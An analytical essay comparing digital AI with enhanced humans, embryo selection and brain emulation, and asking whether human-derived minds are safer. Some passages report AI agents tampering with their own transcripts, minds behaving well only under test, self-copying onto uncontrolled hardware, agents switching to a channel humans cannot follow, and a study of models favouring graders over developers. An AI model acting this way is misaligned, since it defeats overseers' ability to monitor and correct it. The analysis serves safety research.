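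A machine that learns doesn't have to be digital. Engineers could build it from cheap, low-power analog parts, in which signals vary continuously and no two parts behave quite alike. The machine would learn to use the quirks of its own parts, much as a brain does, but the connection strengths it learned would be useful only with those parts. Copying them into a second machine would be like copying one person's connection strengths into another person's brain, where the neurons have different connections and respond differently. When the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost, which is why Hinton calls this mortal computation.

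The only way to save the knowledge is to train a newer machine on the older one's behavior until it gives similar answers. People teach each other through language, which is slow. Zheng and Meister estimate that English text carries about 1 bit per character, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The figure is low because the next letter is usually easy to guess. A 100-character sentence therefore carries about 100 bits.

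Digital copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, without one having to teach the other. Suppose two copies start with the same weights, and one is trained on chemistry texts while the other is trained on law. Training would raise a particular weight by 0.2 in the first copy and lower it by 0.1 in the second. Both copies instead raise it by the average, 0.05, and average the changes to every other weight in the same way. Each copy then gets some benefit from both sets of texts. Hinton says in an interview clip, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" this way.

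For comparison, Xie and Alanwar put speech at about 39 bits per second, which is at the high end of the estimates. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take about 800 years of non-stop talking. A trillion bits is also about thirty times as much as Zheng and Meister think a person could take in over a hundred years without sleep. Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. An abstract for a later lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, puts the advantage in sharing information at "millions of times".

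The comparison with speech is misleading, though, because most of the trillion bits in the message are not new information. Suppose one copy reads a book of a million characters, which contains about a million bits. Anyone with the same starting weights and the same book could work out the same weight changes, so the changes can't contain more information about the world than the book does. A person could read that book in six to ten hours.

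Pooling is still a huge advantage because so many copies can do it. If a thousand copies each read a different thousand books, all of them gain something from a million books. One person, taking eight hours per book and reading without a break, would need about 900 years. So Hinton's conclusion holds, but it depends more on having many copies that read quickly than on the trillion bits.

Sharing what has been learned has other limits. According to Genewein and colleagues, only copies that are alike can share raw learning signals. They also note that a record of what another agent saw and did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, because it may not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Hinton's argument is about acquiring knowledge, and a system that has read a million books will know more than any person but might not reason better than every person.

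Ororbia and Friston argue in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that artificial general intelligence may require computation that is inseparable from its hardware. If it does, the most capable AI systems will be as hard to copy and back up as people are. Their claim has become harder to believe as ordinary digital systems have improved, but someone may still build such machines to save energy.

A mortal computer made of silicon would be artificial but still have most of a brain's limitations. The neurons that learned to play Doom have them too, even though they were trained. The advantages in this section therefore come from being digital, and they look like advantages of being artificial only because today's AI is digital.

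### Editing and backing up a mind

A digital mind with access to its own code could also change how it thinks. In the simplest case, Sotala imagines an AI that finds a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses and switches to it. Better algorithms can bring large gains. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

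A digital mind might design new mental modules for itself. People have a visual cortex that picks out objects in changing light, and Sotala discusses an equivalent for computer code, which would let a mind see what two programs have in common as easily as we see that a shirt is blue. A digital mind might also remove its own boredom and fatigue. Even if an emulation couldn't edit its own motives, someone could save it while it was rested and keen, run it until it tired, and then restore the saved version.

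Backups make experiments much less risky. A digital mind could change thousands or millions of copies of itself, test each one for a long time and delete the ones that got worse. Brain surgeons work on the only copy of a brain and can't undo a mistake.

But a mind can be easy to access and still hard to understand. Sotala stresses that many of the advantages depend on how easy minds are to understand and modify. A mind might improve itself quickly if intelligence follows from a compact theory that it could grasp, but progress could be slow if intelligence is a large collection of special tricks. An emulation would be at a disadvantage to an AI that engineers had built to be easy to modify, because it would inherit a brain that nobody designed or fully understands. Neural networks have a similar disadvantage, because training sets their weights and engineers don't choose them one by one.

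Self-editing can also harm the mind that does it. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that wants to stop worrying about its friends dying, so it gives itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may not want to remove the delusion. A mind that cares about its goals has good reason to edit itself carefully, and might refuse changes it couldn't test.

Genewein and colleagues expect that an AI could move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running, or spread its parts over several computers. An AI that lost its computer but had a recent backup elsewhere would lose only what it had learned since that backup.

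### How many researchers fit in a data centre?

We can put rough numbers on all this. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types two words per second, so

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The other activities surveyed range from about 5 bits per second for memorising random digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The eyes take in around a billion bits per second, so almost none of that information affects what a person does.

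In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings about conscious tasks "airtight" but says that rates could be much higher if we include unconscious processes like walking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that the estimates all come from people using a natural body on tasks with fixed rules. The information rate is also a poor guide to how well someone thinks. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of thirty legal moves produces about 5 bits, however good the move is.

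Chan and colleagues count work instead. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens per day. Using their figure of 500,000 tokens for a day of research,

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

They allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They conclude that a single developer could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top researchers. The leading companies currently employ thousands.

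Counting bits gives a similar answer. A token is about four characters long, so at about one bit per character, 10 trillion tokens contain about 40 trillion bits. A typist who works for eight hours at 10 bits per second produces 288,000 bits, so the company could match the output of about 140 million expert typists. This estimate is higher than the 20 million mostly because models write out a lot of their reasoning, while researchers keep most of theirs in their heads.

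These figures could easily be wrong. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, but it could cost far more. The company would also have to stop using the hardware for anything else, including serving its customers. Amdahl's law suggests that 20 million researchers wouldn't make discoveries thousands of times faster than a few thousand do, because some problems have to be solved in order and most experiments take time. Chan and colleagues add that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many there are.

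Even so, only a very large error would make copying unimportant. In 2012, Sotala roughly estimated that a digital mind using the hacking methods of the time could take over enough home computers to run 12,000 copies of itself. The low end of the new range is more than a hundred times that, on hardware one company already has.

### What brains do better

Brains use much less energy than digital computers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most laptops, and Hinton accepts that digital computers need a lot of power to be exact. Genewein and colleagues list high energy use as the most notable disadvantage of digital intelligence.

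The brain's advantage in energy efficiency may not matter very much. If running 20 million AI researchers took ten gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, each would use 500 watts, or 25 times as much as a brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $1.20 per day. If the same power ran only 2 million of them, each would cost $12 per day, which is still tiny compared with a researcher's salary. Energy could limit how many digital minds there are, but it is unlikely to make each one too expensive. Dependence on power also has a safety advantage, because a mind that needs a data centre is easier to find and unplug than one that runs on food.

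Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argues that the brain's narrow connection to the world might be good for it. In *Living Together* (2017), he suggests that the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence is the ratio between how much each can communicate and how much it can compute. His slides for *The Atomic Human* (2025) put human communication at 2,000 bits per minute and machine communication at 600 billion, 300 million times as much.

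As Genewein and colleagues summarise his view, people can say so little that they have to work out what others already know and what they will understand. This forces them to build deep models of the world and of one another, and to think in abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to do this, so it may not learn to form such abstractions, or may form quite different ones.

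If Lawrence is right, digital minds could have a serious weakness in the kind of thinking that science and politics require. But a narrow channel isn't the only thing that forces a mind to abstract. A network has to fit an enormous amount of text into a limited number of weights, so it too is under pressure to summarise. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that language models compress concepts more than people do, recovering the boundaries of human categories but discarding fine distinctions that people keep. If digital minds had no need for coarse abstractions, we would expect the opposite.

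Models also learn from human writing, so they can pick up abstractions that people formed under pressure. Genewein and colleagues think this works at least to some degree, but aren't sure it is enough. It has been enough for AI systems to settle famous open problems in mathematics. The argument may be stronger in areas where human writing is a poor guide, or where nobody has found the right concepts yet.

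Lawrence's point about different abstractions is perhaps more worrying. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents talking in English each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow. The builders presumably intended this, but the switch makes sense for any two machines, because English suits much slower listeners. Xie and Alanwar think language may not be the best medium for a model's internal reasoning either. They warn that if models stop reasoning in language, people will find it harder to check what the models are doing.

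### Pausing, testing and rolling back

Most of these mechanisms matter because they make a mind more capable or help it improve faster. If an AI and an enhanced human are equally capable and improving equally quickly, it matters little that the AI got there by having more memory or pooling what its copies had learned. How easily people can control each of them still matters, and digital form has some large advantages for safety there.

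People can stop a program between any two steps and leave it for a year, and it can do nothing in the meantime. They can copy it, put the copies through thousands of simulated emergencies, and then reset each one so that it remembers none of them. They can look at every weight and every intermediate result. If they find that an update made the system's goals worse, they can go back to the previous version. Sotala describes how a mind could improve itself by testing modified copies and deleting the bad ones. The same procedure works just as well for people trying to make a mind safer.

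An emulation would allow all of these tests, which are impossible with an enhanced human. Psychologists could interview an enhanced human, for example, but they couldn't make the subject forget the interview and then repeat it with a different first question. If the emulation is conscious, though, the tests might amount to tormenting and killing people, so there would be strong moral reasons not to use some of them.

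They also work less well than they sound. People can see all of a network's trillion weights without knowing what it is planning. Tests on copies are informative only if a copy behaves in the test as it would outside, and a mind that could tell the difference might behave well only when tested. Chan and colleagues report that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and the UK AI Security Institute came to a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so investigators can't assume that such records are accurate.

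The safeguards also require people to control every copy. If a misaligned AI gets a copy onto hardware that its makers don't control, pausing or rolling back the original doesn't stop the copy. The features that made the AI easy to manage then help it survive and spread. It can multiply wherever it finds enough suitable hardware and keep backups in several countries, and getting rid of it would mean destroying or wiping every machine that holds its weights.

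A digital mind should be considerably easier to control than an equally capable human before it escapes, provided that its makers use the tools they have, but it would be much harder to stop afterward. An enhanced human who turned against everyone else would have been hard to test beforehand and impossible to restore to an earlier state, but the police would have only one person to find.

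## How fast and how far biological intelligence could grow

There are other ways to raise biological intelligence, even though a brain can't move to faster hardware. Parents could choose or edit their children's genes, surgeons could connect brains to computers, and laboratories could grow neural tissue outside the body. For each, we need to know how much one round of improvement adds and how long it takes.

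### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these routes that companies already sell. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The parents then use the embryo with the highest score.

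Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. They simulated 10 million couples and, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), assumed that one couple's embryos would differ in IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. (The standard deviation measures spread, and for IQ in the whole population it is 15.) A short formula reproduces their results. It follows from the model that Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) set out in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*:

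gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × m(n).

R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. We halve it because only half of the population's genetic variation occurs between siblings. The last term, m(n), is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. A spread of 7.5 points corresponds to an R² of 0.5.

| Embryos to choose from | m(n) | IQ gain, 2014 estimate (R² = 0.5) | IQ gain with a 2026 score (R² = 0.19) |
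|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 only roughly doubles the gain, and Karavani and colleagues put the increase at a factor of 1.7. The accuracy of the score matters a lot, and in 2014 nobody had a score nearly as accurate as the estimate assumed. *SRG 4*, the notes of a 2014 reading group on superintelligence, lists genetic studies that could predict 1 or 2 percent of the variation.

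By 2019 the figure was about 4 percent. Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and found that selecting the highest-scoring of ten would gain about 3 IQ points. Selecting from five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, would gain about 2.5. They also found that the score says little about how a particular child will turn out. Even if it predicted 15 percent of the variation, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125. In 28 large families with adult children, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

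Nucleus Genomics announced a much better score in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the score uses about 7 million variants and explains about 19 percent of the variation. The company's figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, so the gain is calculated, not measured in children who were selected as embryos.

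The estimate of 7.2 may be too high. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the most that ten embryos could offer at about 6 points, which is less than the average difference between two tests of the same person a month apart. The disagreement may be partly about measurement, since short IQ tests are noisy and a polygenic score can predict ability better than it predicts test results. A family may also end up with its second or third choice because, as *Embryo selection* describes, doctors work down the ranked list until an embryo leads to a healthy birth. *PEStimate*, a model of screening for disease, allows for failed implantation and shows that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, adds that most polygenic scores come from studies of Europeans and are less accurate for everyone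 else.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the evidence doesn't support using such scores on embryos, but Nucleus sells them. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) describes a service that covers about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as intelligence.

A couple with ten embryos can therefore probably expect a gain of 3 to 7 IQ points. It will take about two decades before the child can do any research, and perhaps 25 years before the child has children. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

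### Ten generations in a dish

They thought a related technique could do far more. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the technique's current form in 2009. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Each round would take about six months. With an ideal score, picking the best one in ten embryos each round would add up to 65 IQ points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten.

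Nobody has done this in humans. The main obstacle is making working sperm and eggs from stem cells, and the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expects the first birth from such cells by 2033. Shulman and Bostrom also warn about inbreeding. A laboratory would need many donors or have to use much of its selection to remove harmful genes. The children would also be less closely related to the couple raising them, which might deter many couples.

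We shouldn't take the 130 points literally. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and a score of 230 would be almost nine standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. The calculation also assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has studied. With the 2026 genetic score, the total would be about 80 points, if the score stayed accurate as repeated selection produced combinations of variants that no living person has. Still, a third of the 130 points would put the average child above about 99.8 percent of people today, so the ceiling for biological minds could be well above the present human range.

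### Editing genes

Selection can only use variants that the parents already have. Editing could introduce others, but it requires much more knowledge, because an editor has to change the variants that actually affect intelligence, while selection can also use variants that merely tend to occur alongside them. Porneso points out that almost all the relevant variants lie in DNA with no known function, and that it is hard to establish what any of them does.

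The number of edits is another problem. A typical variant for height adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre per copy, while the standard deviation of men's height is about 6 centimetres. If variants for intelligence have similarly small effects, raising IQ by one standard deviation would take between 60 and 600 correct edits. Children have been born from edited embryos, but with far fewer edits. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a representative of the screening company Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

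D'Agostino (2026) argues in *Optimized Offspring* that embryo editing tightens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. Editing would certainly be faster than natural selection. But every edited embryo still has to grow up, so a round of editing takes as long as a round of embryo selection.

### Implants and cultured neurons

A brain implant would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Implants have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and allowed paralysed people to communicate and control robot arms. These uses all restore lost abilities, and no implant has made a healthy person substantially more intelligent.

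*SRG 4* summarises why it may be hard to increase intelligence by connecting directly to the brain. Surgery is risky, our senses already get information into the brain very well, and the bottleneck is probably elsewhere in the brain. People already use only a tiny fraction of what their eyes take in, so a faster connection wouldn't help much by itself.

New implants might appear every few years, so a round of improvement could be much shorter than a human generation. But an implant that did enough of the thinking to make someone vastly more capable would effectively be an AI connected to a person, and most of the growth would come from the digital part.

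Growing neurons in a dish requires neither surgery nor waiting for a child to grow up. The culture that learned to play Doom had about one neuron for every 500,000 in a human brain. Researchers are also trying to compute with organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. These have more of a brain's three-dimensional structure, but they usually lack blood vessels, so the cells in the middle starve if the ball grows beyond a few millimetres. Growing a new culture takes weeks or months. Each round of improvement could therefore be about as short as one for AI, but cultures have so far done only very simple tasks, and nobody knows how to make each one reliably more capable than the last.

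### What limits a brain

Some of the limits on human intelligence come from having a body. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to share the body's food supply. Training a language model can take tens of megawatts, while the brain uses 20 watts (Ganguli, 2026, *Toward a Science of Intelligence*). Doubling the brain's power would require about 410 extra kilocalories per day. That would have been a serious burden for our ancestors, but it is a small meal for most people today. A brain in a vat, supplied with oxygen and sugar by a pump, would avoid these limits on head size and food.

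Biological intelligence depends on neurons, whose signals are slow. Even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, so crossing a brain 15 centimetres wide takes at least 1.5 milliseconds. A ball of tissue ten times as wide would have a thousand times the volume, but a signal would take ten times as long to cross it. Many fibres are a hundred times slower than the fastest, and a signal on those would take 1.5 seconds to cross the larger ball.

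Wiring makes this worse. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 1,000 per neuron. If the number of neurons doubled and each one still connected to the same fraction of the others, the number of connections would quadruple. The extra wiring would take up space, pushing the neurons further apart and making every wire longer. A very large brain would have to keep most of its connections local, so it might work more like a group of minds that communicate slowly than like one quick mind.

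It is less clear whether human childhood is long because of the body or because of neurons. Ganguli estimates that a person learns language from about 100 million words, compared with about ten trillion for a language model. Hearing 100 million words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute would take about 15 months without a break. Neural tissue probably couldn't learn without breaks, and it also needs time to mature. Even so, a vat-grown brain might not need twenty years to reach adult ability.

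| Limit | Would a vat-grown brain escape it? |
|---|---|
| Size of the skull and birth canal | Yes |
| Food supply | Mostly, if a pump could reach every cell |
| Years of growth and education | Perhaps partly |
| Slow signals | No |
| Wiring that grows faster than the number of neurons | No |

### Gain per round and length of round

With ten embryos and the 2026 score, embryo selection gains 7.2 points every 25 years, or about 0.3 points per year.

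There is no agreed way to convert improvements in AI models into IQ points, so suppose that a new generation of models arrives every six months and brings the same gain as embryo selection.

| Route | Gain per round | Length of round | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten embryos, 2026 score | 7.2 points | 25 years | 0.3 |
| 1,000 embryos, ideal score | 24.3 points | 25 years | 1.0 |
| Ten laboratory rounds with an ideal score, then upbringing | up to 130 points | 30 years | up to 4.3 |
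| AI models, assuming an equal gain | 7.2 points | 6 months | 14.4 |

The AI improves 50 times as fast, entirely because its rounds are shorter. A model generation could gain as little as 0.14 points and still keep pace with embryo selection. Selecting from 1,000 embryos with an ideal score would make the biological gain about 3.4 times as large, but it would have to be 50 times as large, or 360 points per round, to match the AI. If model generations took a year, the AI would still improve 25 times as fast.

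Iterated selection does much better, but mainly because it fits ten rounds into five years. Researchers select for a high score alone in each round, and find out only decades later whether the resulting people are more intelligent, or healthy.

A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrites Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. The reasoning is as good as the original, but each generation has to grow up before it can contribute. Ordinary researchers can improve the technology in the meantime, and they raised the accuracy of genetic scores about tenfold between 2014 and 2026. But those improvements help only future embryos, because nobody can choose a different genome for an adult.

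### Civilisation as the comparison

All of this treats biological intelligence as a property of brains, but one could object that a whole civilisation is the better comparison. Ganguli dates the modern human brain to about 300,000 years ago and notes that people went from Newton's physics to Einstein's in only ten generations. Brains can hardly have changed over those ten generations. *SRG 4* suggests that developments such as writing, printing, currency, larger populations and better government made human groups more capable.

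IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century without any genetic selection, though the rise may be ending. That is 7.5 points in 25 years, slightly more than the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos, and it reached whole populations, not just children conceived through IVF. Proposed explanations include better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families.

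Slow brains don't imply slow growth in what people can do together. A useful method can spread around the world within months, without waiting for a new generation. The objection also applies to enhanced humans. Another commenter on *SRG 4* points out that someone far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann still couldn't become an expert in every field, because there isn't enough time to learn them all. Such a person would depend on other specialists, as everyone does now.

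But AI draws on human culture too. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of what civilisation took thousands of years to work out, whereas each new person has to learn it again. Civilisation can also grow faster by using AI. One reader on *SRG 4* argued that a team of humans with better and better AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. If people can keep up with AI only by relying on it, their growth rate is no longer biological, and they would lose it if the AI stopped cooperating.

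## Are minds of human origin safer?

Suppose an enhanced human did become as capable as an advanced AI, and went on improving just as quickly. The human might still be less dangerous, because people and AI systems get their goals in different ways. The case for this has three premises:

1. Nearly all humans share social motives that evolution gave them, such as affection, sympathy and a wish for approval.
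2. Enhancing a person, or emulating a human brain, leaves those motives in place.
3. A mind with those motives is unlikely to want everyone dead, however capable it becomes.

If all three hold, the second step towards catastrophe fails for human-derived minds, because their goals never come far enough apart from everyone else's.

The argument is about origin, so it covers an emulation running on chips as well as a person with edited genes. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the term in its title to any superhuman mind whose functional architecture closely resembles a human brain's, whatever it is made of. The post claims that creating such a mind before AGI "solves the alignment problem and the control problem by avoiding them entirely". But its definition also includes coarse simulations that use the brain's layout and have never had a human life,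 and the argument's premises are much less plausible for those.

### Enhancing people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is probably the best-known supporter of enhancing people before building powerful AI. In a post that a commenter quotes under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he writes that today's civilisation wouldn't solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because academic institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. "You'd need intelligence augmentation first," he adds. According to a MIRI footnote that another reader quotes in a discussion of the update, he and his colleague Nate Soares both think humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance people, for instance by uploading them, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This depends on a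 worldwide agreement to hold off building powerful AI in the meantime.

*We have to Upgrade* reaches a similar conclusion. It predicted AGI within three or four years and loss of control two or three years later, and it describes brain-computer interfaces as one of the most neglected ways to work on AI safety.

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about competence. It requires enhanced people to be good enough at alignment research and decent enough to do it honestly, but not to be safe at every level of power. A research team whose members were all somewhat cleverer than today's best scientists couldn't take over the world. The three premises are easier to believe for this proposal than for the more ambitious one of putting a human-derived superintelligence in charge.

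*Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, on LessWrong, raises the objection that someone with an IQ of 200 might be no better than anyone else at controlling an AI with an IQ of 2,000. That is a fair objection about controlling a hostile AI, but less so about designing one that isn't hostile. Another objection there, which is harder to answer, is that anyone who could connect a brain to computer hardware that made it vastly more intelligent could probably use the same hardware to build a superintelligence without the brain.

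According to the 2024 update, MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to speed up smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. They gave up that assumption after looking into alignment. The case for enhancing people doesn't depend on it, since the enhanced people only have to stay about as decent as they were.

### People with far more power

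The first premise is limited to "nearly all" because there are exceptions. Stalin and Pol Pot had human brains and human childhoods. Some people enjoy cruelty, and a few openly hope for human extinction.

Suppose one person in a hundred lacks ordinary compassion, and no test can identify them. If a programme enhanced 50 people, the chance of including at least one such person would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Careful selection would help, but whoever ran the programme might select for loyalty to themselves. Ambitious people would also be the most eager to volunteer. Offering enhancement to everyone would avoid favouritism, but would also make it available to people who hope for extinction.

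On the other hand, the remaining 49 could probably stop the one who turned out to be dangerous, if they were about as capable. People differ, so a bad one usually faces opposition from others. Copies of a single AI don't provide this protection, because they all have the same goals.

A different problem with the third premise is that decent behaviour depends partly on circumstances. An official who starts taking bribes when the auditors leave may have had the same motives all along. Human social motives evolved in groups of near-equals, where even the strongest man had to sleep, and two or three others could kill him if he became unbearable. Shame, gratitude and a sense of fairness worked well in those groups, but nobody knows how they would work in a mind that no group could restrain. AI developers similarly worry about how systems will behave in situations unlike anything in their training.

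How people treat animals is the best evidence of how they treat beings far less capable than themselves. Most people say they care about animals, yet farms kill tens of billions of them every year, many after miserable lives. People also spend money protecting gorillas, which can do nothing for them in return. Hardly anyone wants chickens to go extinct, but chickens have no control over how people treat them.

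This suggests that the third premise may be true but not enough. In the four-step argument, permanent loss of control is a catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. Rule by a dictator who never aged and whom nobody could overthrow would be such a loss, even if the dictator had no wish to kill everyone. Human origin is therefore a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to stay free.

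### What enhancement might change

No human brain is superintelligent, so making one superintelligent means adding to it or changing it. If engineers add a computer that does most of the thinking, they have to make sure it serves the person's wishes, which is the ordinary alignment problem. If they change the brain itself, they may change the parts that shape the person's character.

Small changes to a brain can have large effects on motives. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease mimic dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use for signalling, and have made a minority of patients gamble compulsively. This side effect occurred even though doctors had tested the drugs in clinical trials.

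The risk depends on the method. A child selected from ten embryos has an ordinary mixture of the parents' genes and grows up in a family, so there is little reason to expect unusual values. Ten rounds of selection in a laboratory would be riskier, because variants that raise intelligence may also affect temperament.

Values may also change without anything going wrong in the brain. Someone who becomes much better at reasoning may conclude that some of their old commitments were based on mistakes. This isn't always bad, since many people turned against slavery after thinking harder about it. But other people would have trouble telling moral progress from a clever rationalisation. If Yudkowsky is right that today's institutions can't recognise good alignment research, they may be no better at judging whether an enhanced person still cares about the rest of us.

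People could reduce this risk by enhancing volunteers in small steps and pausing to see how each one changes. Biological enhancement is slow, which leaves time to notice a problem in one group before enhancing the next. But the slow pace doesn't help if people feel they have to keep up with AI.

### Emulating a brain

Making an emulation would not require enhancing anyone's brain, at least at first, because its makers would copy a brain that already works. They would first preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan the slices with microscopes. Software would then trace each neuron through the slices, identify its type and estimate the strength of its connections. Finally, the makers would add a model of how each type of neuron behaves and run the emulation on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings.

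The 2026 map of a male fruit fly's nervous system covers about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Larger animals' brains are harder to map, but researchers have made progress on pieces of them. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with recordings of activity from tens of thousands of the neurons in it.

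Storing a finished human wiring map would be easy in comparison. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits. With 11 more bits for a rough connection strength, 100 trillion connections would need about 600 terabytes, which would fit on thirty large hard drives. The hard parts are getting the map and learning enough about how living neurons behave to make it work.

To be safe, the emulation must also accurately reproduce the traits that matter for safety, such as sympathy and restraint. Its makers could test its memory and arithmetic quickly, but these traits are harder to check.

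In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that work on emulation would teach researchers how the brain learns before they could copy a particular person. They could then use those principles to build a brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI with some of the brain's abilities but without any person's affections. He thought such an AI might be especially unsafe, because its makers could copy mechanisms they didn't fully understand.

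Bostrom also pointed out that emulations wouldn't remove the danger from AI, because someone would probably still build AI later, and the world would then go through two dangerous transitions. If building AI directly carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk, starting with emulations is safer overall only if it lowers the later risk from AI below about 17 percent, since 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.167) = 0.25. The risk might well fall that far if emulated researchers could work on alignment for the equivalent of centuries.

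Language models, which owe little to brain scanning, have since overtaken both emulation and the brain-inspired AI that worried Bostrom. His argument now matters most for Yudkowsky's plan to pause AI while scientists work on emulation. Such an agreement would also have to stop them from using what they learn to build brain-inspired AI, which could be hard to enforce when both kinds of work need the same experiments.

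If an emulation did work, anyone who had the file could copy it and speed it up. A million copies of one volunteer would have much the same character, so the protection that comes from people being different would largely disappear. To an emulation running at 100 times normal speed, a ten-second reply from an ordinary person would feel like a wait of about 17 minutes, and after ten years it would have experienced a thousand. There is no evidence about what would happen to a person's affections over that much time or in such isolation.

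Human motives could also lead emulations to rebel. A company might run emulations as unpaid workers and delete them when it no longer needed them. People would have good reason to resent this treatment, and the more faithful an emulation is, the more we should expect it to react as a person would.

### An AI that learned from people

Language models blur the distinction between human and artificial origin because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers first train a model to predict text. The model can better predict what a character in a novel or a person in an argument will say next if it represents what that person wants. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a model's motivations as the high-level features it uses to simulate such personas. On this view, a language model's motives are partly human in origin, even though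 it had no human upbringing.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), compares the values that the model Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each have after much more learning and reflection. He calls the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about alignment in future models, but his judgement undermines the assumption that any human-derived mind must have better values than any trained one.

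The human writing that AI systems learn from is mixed and includes the speeches of tyrants. A system can also predict what a kind person would do without being disposed to do it. Developers use further training to bring out the personas they want, but that training has other effects too.

### What later training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model might aim at what its developers intended, or at whatever it believes graders reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

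Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a particular habit and an opposing authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then compared how often each copy showed the habit:

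grader gap = rate when the grader favours the habit − rate when the grader opposes it.

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, and one that always followed the opposing authority would score −100. Without that authority, the test would be ambiguous, because a model might adopt the grader's preferred habit on the assumption that users like it too.

The researchers started with trivial coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to raise capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of those other authorities disagreed, how much the versions favored one over the other changed comparatively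 little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone.

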